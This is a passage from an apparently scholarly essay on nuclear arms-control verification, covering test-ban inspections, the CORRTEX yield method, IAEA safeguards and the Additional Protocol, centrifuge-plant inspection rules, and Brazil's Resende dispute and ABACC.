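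The disclosure argument explains the Soviet side better. It explains why the Soviets offered so few visits and talked of spies, but it does not explain the exact number very well. If three visits a year were tolerable, it is hard to see why seven, with guards and agreed routes, would have been a disaster. Khrushchev also withdrew the offer of three visits just after the West had moved towards his position, and Wiesner suspected that he might not want a test ban at all.

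In Coe and Vaynman's framework, American politics kept the minimum acceptable level of inspection high while Soviet secrecy kept the maximum low, and a change in either might have produced a treaty. But the case is weaker evidence for the disclosure argument than Khrushchev's remarks suggest. The two sides never agreed on how an inspection would work, so nobody found out whether strict rules for inspections would have satisfied him.

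### The threshold treaty and the joint experiment

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limits underground weapon tests from 31 March 1976 onward to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The original text does not provide for inspectors. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, but both said they would respect the limit.

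Everyone could now detect an explosion, but measuring its yield was difficult. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, reports the State Department's estimate that distant seismographs were accurate to within a factor of two, 95 percent of the time. A 150-kiloton test might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. A country that cheated would still be taking a risk, since a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and two such tests had one chance in 1,600 of both appearing to be within it.

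Earlier administrations had considered this good enough, but from 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for measurements at the test site itself, which it expected to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Lamb points out that seismographs could probably match that accuracy if the two sides calibrated them with a few explosions of known size, and that the administration never explained why it needed such precision. *The politics of verification* (1993) argues more harshly that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties to keep testing. This case supports Gallagher more clearly than the quota does, because the standard rose while the science was improving.

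The Soviet Union, which preferred seismic methods, suggested in April 1987 that the two sides compare techniques at each other's sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side exploded one of its own bombs while the other measured the blast. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The agreement on procedures ran to 105 single-spaced pages. The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig and fly it across Soviet territory in American military transports, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes, although an American plane over the country had helped to wreck a summit in 1960.

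The Nevada test was a poor demonstration of the method's accuracy. Lamb cites press reports that experts expected about 140 kilotons and that American seismographs agreed, while the two American on-site measurements came out slightly above 150 and 160. If the method was as accurate as the State Department said, such a result had about one chance in 300. The White House nonetheless declared the method effective and non-intrusive in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, with a long new protocol on verification.

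### Measuring a bomb with a cable

The protocol lets the visiting side choose between seismic and on-site measurement for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, or use both. For the seismic method, it may install its own instruments at three stations in the host's country. The on-site method is called hydrodynamic because rock flows like a fluid under the pressure of a nearby nuclear explosion. It works as follows:

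1. The host drills a second hole about 11 metres from the one that will hold the bomb, and at least 30 metres deeper.
2. The visitors lower electrical cables into it, and the host fills both holes.
3. The shock wave from the explosion crushes a cable, first at the point nearest the bomb and then further and further up.
4. In the American system, called CORRTEX, a recorder on the surface sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. The pulse bounces back from the crushed point, and the time it takes shows how much cable is left.
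5. Analysts convert the length into the distance R that the shock wave has travelled from the bomb. If the cable hangs straight at a distance d, its length down to the first crushed point was L₀, and its length is now L, then R = √(d² + (L₀ − L)²).
6. They find the yield W that best fits the measured distances.

For the last step, the Reagan administration favoured a formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory:

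R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is in metres, W is in kilotons, and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton bomb has travelled about 15.1 metres, and the wave from a 300-kiloton bomb about 17.1 metres. Doubling the yield moves the wave only two metres further, so small surveying errors matter when estimating the yield. According to Lamb, a one-metre error changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

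The numbers in the formula come from past explosions, mostly in Nevada, and different rock could give a different result. The protocol therefore entitles the visitors to rock samples. It also requires special arrangements for bombs in unusually large containers, which could distort the shock wave.

### Keeping the bomb's secrets out of the cable

A nuclear explosion also gives off an electromagnetic pulse, which a cable 11 metres away picks up. Lamb warns that a detailed analysis of this pulse would reveal sensitive information about the bomb's design and performance. The visitors need the pulse only to establish the exact moment of the explosion, from which they time the shock wave.

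The protocol therefore requires an "anti-intrusiveness device" in every cable between the hole and the visitors' recorder. The device interrupts any signal unrelated to the shock wave, and a separate circuit extracts the timing. The host supplies the device from models that both sides have approved, the visitors install it while the host watches, and each side may test it in the other's presence. Once everyone has left the area, only the host can trigger the device. The two signals are easier to separate because the sensitive pulse arrives almost at once, while the shock wave from a 150-kiloton bomb takes about half a millisecond to reach the cable.

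The host might still worry about hidden sensors in the visitors' equipment, and the visitors might worry that the host would tamper with it. So the visitors bring two identical sets of the main equipment. The host picks one for the test and may spend up to 30 days examining the other. If the visitors bugged one set, the host would have an even chance of getting it to examine, and if they bugged both, it certainly would. Before choosing, the host randomly mixes the two sets of cables that go into the hole.

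Similar rules cover what the visitors take home. They make two identical copies of the data. The host chooses one, and the visitors keep only the other. They may request photographs of the equipment and the outside of the bomb's container, but the host normally takes the pictures.

These rules allowed up to 35 foreign specialists to work beside a nuclear weapon at a standard test, far closer than any inspector would have come under the 1963 quota. Unlike those inspectors, they would visit a known site at an agreed time, after the host had prepared for them. The new protocol confined the disclosure to one place, which the old quota could not do. Soviet politics had also changed, and it is unclear from this case whether that change or the confined disclosure mattered more. The protocol was little used because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990, before the treaty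 took effect, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

### The comprehensive ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, so it brings back the problem of 1958. A secret test could happen anywhere, and a cable is useful only if the host announces the explosion beforehand. The treaty relies on a worldwide network of sensors and, when a signal remains suspicious, on inspection. Instead of an annual quota, each inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. This makes it harder to get a frivolous request approved, but it also makes each decision partly political.

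The inspectors would search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres under managed access, meaning entry to sensitive places under agreed limits. The host may cover equipment, restrict radiation measurements to those relevant to a test, and declare small areas off limits. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a test there. Kennedy had promised Khrushchev that "some arrangement can be worked out" for sensitive defence sites, and these rules provided one 34 years later.

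No government has yet used the treaty's inspections to investigate a real suspicion, because the treaty is not in force. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996, according to the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), but takes effect only after 44 listed states have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty, already runs the sensor network and rehearses inspections. Its *HA08 North repaired* reports that in 2026 it brought a listening station in the Indian Ocean back into service after 12 years, giving the network full underwater coverage for the first time.

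In November 2025 the director of the CIA backed President Trump's claim that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons. *Proceedings December 2025* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether the United States should reconsider ratifying the test ban treaty. An inspection might help settle such a claim, but no government can demand one until the treaty enters into force.

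## Inspecting civil nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 with the backing of the United States and the Soviet Union, which five years earlier had given up on inspecting each other's territory for underground tests. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts IAEA safeguards, including inspections, on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Vaynman and Volpe consider the treaty a leading example of how intrusive inspection becomes tolerable when the technology is isolated.

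### Why the treaty needed inspectors

Because the same plants can make material for reactors or bombs, a ban on nuclear weapons that ignored civil plants would have been nearly impossible to verify. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1963 US intelligence estimate that the early stages of a plutonium programme are "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In December 1967, the State Department official Philip Farley wrote that satellites and spies could often locate a plant, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

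The IAEA already inspected some plants before the NPT, but according to an IAEA paper, these older agreements covered only specified facilities or materials. A country could therefore admit inspectors to an imported reactor and build a second one that they never saw. In principle, the NPT closed this gap by extending safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use.

### What West Germany feared in 1967

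West Germany had a growing nuclear industry, no nuclear weapons, and Soviet troops across its eastern border. Hughes (1967), who ran the US State Department's intelligence bureau, surveyed the country's objections for the secretary of state in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He reported that several members of parliament and scientists expected IAEA inspectors from Communist countries to carry out industrial espionage in West German nuclear plants. Werner Marx, a conservative defence expert, feared that Moscow would hinder West German research by claiming that civil projects were secretly aimed at building a bomb, which would not require any espionage.

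Western officials replied that a country could veto any inspector and that the procedures gave inspectors no opportunity for espionage. American officials also told the West Germans that the Soviet Union would not object to dropping the safeguards article. If so, Moscow can hardly have been planning to use the article as cover for spies.

According to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, British diplomats reported in 1967 that the governments in Brussels, The Hague, Luxembourg, Paris and Rome, like West Germany's, feared commercial espionage. These governments worried about inspectors from any nuclear-weapon state, including the United States and Britain, which had nuclear industries of their own.

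Hughes attributed West German opposition less to fear of espionage than to resentment at permanent second-class status, suspicion of a deal between Washington and Moscow, and the wish to keep a European nuclear force possible. The American embassy suspected that some critics wanted to keep open the option of a West German bomb. Those critics may have cited trade secrets as a respectable reason to oppose a treaty they disliked on other grounds. But Luxembourg, which nobody suspected of wanting a bomb, also worried about losing trade secrets.

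The military objections in the memo all concern weapons that West Germany might want to have or share, such as nuclear-armed missile defences, and not what inspectors might learn about the country's tanks, airfields or troops. Vaynman and Volpe likewise find that Bonn raised no security risk beyond its civil nuclear programme. *Cablegram from Embassy in Bonn to Department of External Affairs* (1968), sent by the Australian Embassy in August 1968, eight days after Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, reported rising fear of an attack. It listed three things that the Germans considered vital in the treaty, none of which was keeping inspectors away from military secrets: the survival of Euratom (Western Europe's own nuclear inspectorate), freedom to use atomic energy peacefully, and the right of a future united Europe to have nuclear weapons.

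According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials even saw a military benefit in inspection. They thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

This silence about conventional forces fits the firebreak claim but is limited evidence for it. Nobody had proposed sending IAEA inspectors to an army base, so there was little reason to object to it. Much of the record also comes from foreign diplomats' accounts of what West Germans said. It does show that, at a time of real fear, West German officials did not regard a visit to a power station as a way to learn about the army. Power stations are at fixed locations, whereas Khrushchev had been asked to accept visits wherever the ground shook.

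### Euratom and the American offer

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, had six members in 1967: West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its inspectors already checked nuclear material in the members' civil plants. West Germany liked that the inspectors came from partner countries. The Soviet Union saw this as a weakness, because it left allies to check one another.

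In the 1967 talks, the United States held that the treaty had to let Euratom's safeguards continue and that a transition period was essential, according to a history released by the U.S. State Department. The final text allows states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom's members could negotiate together.

According to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"*, Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty, and West Germany signed only in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt replaced him. Even then, it postponed ratification. In a declaration reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), the government insisted that the inspection procedures leave the rights and obligations of Euratom and its members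 unaffected. Tsuzaki (2014), in *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM*, calls the resulting 1973 agreement between the IAEA and Euratom an essential precondition for West German ratification.

Under that agreement, Euratom runs the accounting system and carries out its own inspections, while the IAEA verifies the results, partly by joining Euratom's visits. Coe and Vaynman's third-party monitor is a single body that both sides trust. This arrangement divided the role between Euratom, which the hosts trusted to keep their secrets, and the IAEA, which outsiders trusted to report cheating.

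Countries without nuclear weapons also complained that inspections would burden their industries while leaving American, Soviet and British plants alone. President Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 with an offer quoted in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013). Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would admit the IAEA to all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the offer covered both government and private plants. American firms would therefore face the same risk as West German ones if inspectors leaked trade secrets.

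The United States' offer to accept safeguards on its peaceful nuclear activities exposed very little. The treaty did not require it to accept any, as Carter explained in a message on the resulting agreement. The IAEA's governing board did not approve the agreement until September 1976. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made similar agreements, but the agency has done little inspection under any of the five.

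Hibbs attributes this mainly to cost, since inspecting a power reactor reveals very little if its owner already has nuclear weapons. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering all nuclear material in the five states, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 the agency then needed for all its existing work. The United States had offered to share the burden of inspection, but most of it stayed with other countries.

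### The protections in the model agreement

The rules for inspecting countries without nuclear weapons are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. The agency's board asked the director general to use it as the basis for negotiating with each state. Its stated objective is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Several paragraphs respond directly to the fears of 1967, and most of the protections come with a qualification:

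| Paragraph | Protection for the host | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets and may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person | It may give specific information to its board, and to staff who need it |
| 8 | It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must be willing to read especially sensitive design papers on the state's premises | The papers must stay available for further examination |
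| 9 and 85 | It needs the state's consent to each inspector, and must disclose the person's nationality and qualifications | The board may act if repeated refusals impede inspections |
| 46 | The state may request a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step | The agency still has to account for the material passing through |
| 76 | On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the required records | Special inspections may go further, after consultation and with the state's agreement |
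| 89 | The state may send escorts with the inspectors | The escorts may not delay or impede them |

Strategic points are the places in a plant where measurements, taken together, give the agency enough information to account for the nuclear material. Inspectors choose them after studying the plant's design, and the agency and the state then write them into a detailed annex. The idea suited West Germany, whose nuclear engineers at Karlsruhe had promoted instruments at a few fixed points as an alternative to inspectors roaming through a plant.

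The Soviet Union had a seat on the agency's board, so despite the confidentiality rule it could still learn some details if the agency had to report a problem. But it could not use that seat to look through a West German company's files, because the agency may share such information only as far as its safeguards work requires.

The agreement also limits the amount of inspection. A site holding or processing no more than five "effective kilograms" a year receives at most one routine inspection annually. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is:

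effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), while a tonne of uranium enriched to 90 percent counts as 810. Squaring the enrichment concentrates inspectors' time on the material closest to being usable in a bomb. The ceiling on inspections of a power reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a larger plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the ceiling is at least 450.

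### A routine inspection of a fuel plant

The visit to a power station described earlier involved counting fuel assemblies, which are large objects with serial numbers. Accounting is harder at a plant that makes fuel, because the uranium arrives as a gas or powder and leaves as pellets inside metal rods. Under the model agreement, a routine inspection of a plant that uses uranium enriched to 4 percent would go roughly as follows:

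1. The agency gives at least a week's notice, with the inspectors' names and the areas they will visit. For a larger plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the minimum is 24 hours. The agency may also make some routine inspections without notice.
2. The inspectors compare the plant's records with the reports that the state has sent to Vienna.
3. They go to the measurement points, such as the receiving area, the stores and the shipping area. There they count containers, check the scales, weigh some of the material and obtain duplicate samples for analysis.
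4. They check any seals and cameras that the agency has installed.
5. If they need the staff to move a container or run a machine, they have to ask. They may not operate anything themselves or give the staff orders.

The agency then calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − measured closing inventory

Suppose the plant starts the year with 40 tonnes of uranium, receives 300 and ships 298. Its records show it should have 42 tonnes left, but the inspectors find 41.95. The missing 50 kilograms contain about 2 kilograms of uranium-235. If the year's measurements have a combined uncertainty of 300 kilograms (0.1 percent of receipts), measurement error alone could easily produce a gap of this size.

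A similar error matters far more with plutonium. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent, its records could be off by 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms the agency counts as enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras help because they can show that nobody removed anything, even if the measurements aren't precise enough to prove it.

By the end of the visit, the inspectors know how much uranium the plant holds, how enriched it is and where it has been. The agency also knows the plant's capacity and general layout from the design information. These figures are commercially useful because a competitor could learn from them how much the plant produces and how much material it loses. The inspectors don't need the pellet recipe or the furnace settings. They also have no routine right to enter a building the state has not declared, even one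 across the road.

### Natural isolation and negotiated boundaries

One way to test the firebreak claim is to ask what else inspectors would learn on such visits without the written restrictions. At an ordinary power station, they would learn little about the armed forces, even with access to every room.

The valuable secrets of fuel plants and enrichment plants are inside the nuclear industry, next to the material that inspectors measure. The industry's isolation from the rest of the economy therefore could not stop Soviet or American inspectors from learning a West German company's methods. Protection came instead from strategic points, special accounting areas and the right to reject inspectors, all of which took years to negotiate.

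Negotiators also had to define the boundary between civil and military nuclear work. American nuclear weapons were stationed in West Germany, and the US ambassador called it the third largest nuclear country in the world, according to the National Security Archive. IAEA inspectors had no access to these weapons because the treaty's safeguards apply only to peaceful activities. The model agreement also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military uses, such as submarine fuel. The nuclear-weapon states, whose civil and military programmes had developed together, could exclude from safeguards anything they considered important to national security.

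The claim therefore holds for secrets outside the nuclear sector, which is how Vaynman and Volpe state it. It explains much less about how governments protected secrets inside the sector. West Germany's complaints were about these secrets, and most of the protections in INFCIRC/153 were written for them. Without these protections, West Germany might well have stayed out of the treaty, no matter how isolated its power stations were.

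### Iraq's undeclared programme

These boundaries also made it easier to hide a weapons programme. Inspectors who check only declared material at declared plants can confirm that a state's account is correct, but not that it is complete.

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large, secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. They had checked the declared reactor fuel there, but routine inspections gave them no access to the buildings where Iraqi scientists were doing undeclared work.

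The wording of INFCIRC/153 only partly explains why inspectors saw only declared buildings. Its second paragraph gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities, which can be read to include material the state has not declared. Paragraph 73 allows special inspections if the information from the state and from routine visits isn't adequate. But the agency needed some reason to ask for one, and inspectors were unlikely to find it in the declared buildings. The agency could have used its powers more boldly, but it would have had very little evidence to act on.

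An NTI tutorial on safeguards names two other cases that convinced governments the agency needed more tools. South Africa revealed that it had built and then dismantled a secret arsenal, and North Korea failed to provide timely and accurate declarations and then refused to cooperate. In 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. The demand exposed the problem but did not get inspectors access, because North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

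In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the 1972 rules had kept disclosure low by accepting a low chance of detecting undeclared work. That trade-off benefited both West German industry and Iraq's bomb programme.

### Wider entry and managed access

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol as a remedy, which VERTIC's *International agreements* lists as INFCIRC/540. A state adopts the protocol in addition to its existing safeguards agreement. The protocol requires the state to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places.

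The declarations now cover activities that may involve no nuclear material, including certain research, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. The state must also describe every building on a nuclear site. This gives analysts more information to compare. For example, a country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant would need to explain what the parts are for.

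Inspectors may ask to enter any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. At Tuwaitha, this rule would have let them ask to see the building next door. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect dust, because particles too small to see can show that someone has handled highly enriched uranium in a room, even after the equipment has gone. The agency may also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. If the state can't provide access, it can propose another way to settle the question.

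This access is much more intrusive than routine visits to strategic points, so the protocol includes managed access. A state may request it to stop the spread of information that could help others build a bomb, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Facility staff might cover a control panel, switch off a computer screen or lead inspectors along a route that avoids a sensitive machine. But these arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the place.

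The limit on managed access matters because a host could otherwise hide a violation by claiming to protect a trade secret. If the host covers a machine with a sheet, inspectors can still take a dust sample beside it. But a locked room in the only building under suspicion could hide a violation as easily as a trade secret. The protocol doesn't specify how much a host may conceal, so inspectors and hosts have to work that out at each site.

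Most countries have accepted these terms. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear material. The other six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states, whose obligations are narrower. Guinea and Somalia brought a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That would raise the number of states with both from 138 to 140.

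Most states accepted the protocol, including West European countries with large nuclear industries, even though it removed much of the protection that strategic points had provided. Their acceptance is better evidence for the firebreak claim than West Germany's silence in 1967, because more of them would probably have refused if a full tour of a nuclear site exposed much about a country's other forces. However, managed access still protected secrets within the industry, and some states may have joined because of diplomatic pressure or because they had hardly anything to inspect.

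According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. Fear of disclosure is only one possible reason for not having a protocol. Egypt, for instance, has long resisted further obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty.

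A state that has signed the protocol could still have a secret programme, so the agency must evaluate the state as a whole before drawing what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The European Union noted that the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025, while its evaluation of another 63 continued. For a state without the protocol, the agency can normally confirm the peaceful use only of material that the state has declared.

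The IAEA's everyday work is still mostly counting and watching. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. The images help the agency look for undeclared buildings without the state having to let anyone in.

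## Centrifuge plants and submarine fuel: where civil inspection meets secret designs

Centrifuge designs are trade secrets that could also help a bomb programme. Inspectors have to check the plants that contain them, so nuclear energy's isolation does not protect the designs.

### Why a centrifuge hall is hard to inspect

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, inside a tall cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and a pipe draws off gas that is richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade, in which each group passes its enriched gas to the next. In a commercial hall, several cascades work side by side, each enriching natural uranium for reactor fuel. If the operators changed the pipes so that one cascade fed another, the same machines could produce weapon-grade uranium.

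Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, describe two ways for a state to misuse a civil enrichment plant. It could divert low-enriched uranium to a hidden plant for further enrichment, or it could secretly make highly enriched uranium at the civil plant and remove it. Accounting offers some protection against diversion, because declared material goes missing, but much less against secret production from undeclared uranium. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 percent contains 40 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. The plant's accounts would still balance if that tonne entered and left unrecorded.

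An inspector in the hall might notice the new pipes, but would also see the machines. The size of the outer casing gives an expert some idea of the rotor inside, and an exposed bearing or a control panel could reveal more. The owners had good reason to worry that their designs would leak. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer employed by a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* recounts that in 2004 Khan admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan was an employee, not an inspector, but his case showed what a few well-informed visitors might learn.

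### Six countries negotiate a way in

Governments took more than a decade to agree on a model for inspecting centrifuge plants, mainly because they disagreed about access to the sensitive areas, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). The project itself began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates and six countries with centrifuge technology: the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia.

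The participants had to decide how much access to give inspectors. The most protective option was to keep them out of the cascade hall, measure everything that passed in or out, and watch the boundary with cameras and seals. This would have kept the machines secret, but it would have failed if undeclared uranium could enter by even one undetected route. The least restrictive option was to let inspectors enter the hall freely and often. The American team examined combinations of the two approaches for a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, each allowing a different degree of access to the cascades.

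Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands already shared their centrifuge secrets through a joint enrichment company, Urenco, but Walker's study of declassified documents shows that they failed to reach a common position for much of the first year of the talks. By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch government would settle the inspection terms for the Almelo plant in the Netherlands without them. Walker concludes that the partnership complicated the talks, but that its value in preventing the spread of the technology, together with the access rules that emerged, outweighed the trouble.

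The project concluded on 4 February 1983. According to Menzel's summary, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, the best solution for commercial plants in NPT countries was "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas. Inspectors would do the rest of their work outside those areas. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the participants also wanted the rules to apply equally to every country that held the technology. Otherwise, a company that admitted inspectors would face a commercial risk that its competitors did not. West Germany had made the same complaint in 1967.

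Some details remained unsettled after the parties agreed on the principle. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview for a training series, one participant recalls still negotiating over the project with the Urenco countries and the United States in 1985.

### What a surprise visit can find

Every visit to the centrifuge hall reveals a little about the secret design, so the owners wanted few visits. A small number of visits is more useful if they are unannounced. Operators can hide a violation before a visit they expect, but rearranging the pipes, making the illicit material and putting everything back takes time, and an unannounced visit could come before they finish.

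If inspectors visit on 12 random dates a year and the altered pipes are visible for four weeks, the chance that at least one visit falls within those weeks is 1 − (48/52)¹², or about 62 percent. With four visits a year, it drops to 27 percent. If the pipes are visible for eight weeks, the chance rises to about 87 percent with 12 visits and 49 percent with four. These figures assume that an inspector present during those weeks will recognise the change, which depends on how much of the hall the host leaves uncovered.

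Once inspectors ask to enter, the staff have a short time to put away or cover sensitive items. Escorts then take the inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors compare the pipes and valves with the design the agency has already checked, and look for unexplained connections or places where someone could add or remove gas. They may also hold a radiation detector against a pipe. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and an inspector can estimate the enrichment by comparing their strength with the amount of gas in the pipe. Uranium that has settled on the pipe wall distorts the reading, but the inspector only needs to know whether the gas is still low-enriched.

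Inspectors can do all of this without opening a centrifuge, so the rotor's material, speed and bearing design stay hidden inside the casing. They do learn the layout of the hall and roughly how many machines it has, but the agency already knows most of this from the design information.

The evidence of misuse is therefore mainly in the pipes, not in the centrifuges, which hold most of the valuable secrets. This separation made an agreement possible, but because the pipes and centrifuges are in the same room, the six governments had to negotiate rules that let inspectors examine the pipes without learning too much about the centrifuges.

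### The panels at Resende

Brazil tested the limits of such rules in 2004, as it prepared to open an enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The plant belonged to a state company, but the navy had designed its centrifuges. When IAEA inspectors came in April, they found many of the components hidden by coverings, including panels about two metres high around the machines.

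The Arms Control Association's *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) explains that Brazil regarded the centrifuges as new technology that needed protection from industrial competitors. Officials said the centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier equipment. Squassoni and Fite also mention a claim that the rotor ran on two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil reportedly feared that the two hours available before a surprise visit would not be enough to cover everything sensitive, so it preferred permanent covers.

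A Brazilian diplomat quoted in *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* argued that "visual access is not indispensable", because inspectors could test the plant's surroundings and the uranium going into and out of the centrifuges. The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure nobody was diverting material to a weapons programme. Its tests could show that the declared uranium was accounted for, but not that the pipes hidden behind panels matched the design.

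If the agency made a special concession to Brazil, it would also have found it hard to refuse the next government that asked. It was already inspecting ten centrifuge plants in other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. Some observers estimated that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied.

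In October the two sides tried a compromise. Three IAEA experts spent a day at the plant to judge whether they could do their job under the agreed restrictions, as Dawn reported in *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They saw the pipes and valves, but panels hid other parts. By late November, Brazil had an agreement that let it start enriching small amounts of uranium during a six-to-eight-month trial, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004).

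Under the settlement that Squassoni and Fite describe, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. A casing can hide the bearing, as a panel does, without blocking the view of the room. The agency also planned extra seals and surveillance at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

Brazil's commercial argument had weak points. Squassoni and Fite report a widespread belief that the plant could not cover its costs without a new Brazilian reactor or foreign customers, and Brazil did not plan to export fuel until 2015. Because of the secrecy, no one could check Brazil's claim of better efficiency. Persistent rumours held that Brazil was hiding a design obtained covertly from Germany or Pakistan, and a panel would hide a copied machine as well as an original one. Neither a commercial motive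 nor a copied design implies that Brazil wanted a bomb, and Squassoni and Fite saw no reason to doubt its basic commitment to the NPT. But the case shows that an inspector can infer little from a host's request for secrecy.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Inspectors from the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) also monitored Resende. Brazil and Argentina had been military rivals and had kept parts of their nuclear work secret from each other. Former Brazilian president José Sarney confirmed in 2005 that Brazil's armed forces had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina. After civilian governments returned in the 1980s, the two countries gave up these ambitions, and in 1991 they founded ABACC to check on each other.

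ABACC keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, and sends specialists from each country to inspect plants in the other. Most of these inspectors otherwise work in their own country's nuclear sector, so they know what such a plant should look like, but they could also make use of a competitor's secrets. Each country accepts this risk partly because its own specialists get the same access to the other's plants.

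A four-way agreement links Brazil, Argentina and ABACC to the IAEA, which draws its own conclusions. The IAEA and ABACC divide the work much as the IAEA and Euratom do. But unlike Euratom, which began among allies, ABACC was founded by countries that had recently suspected each other of working on a bomb.

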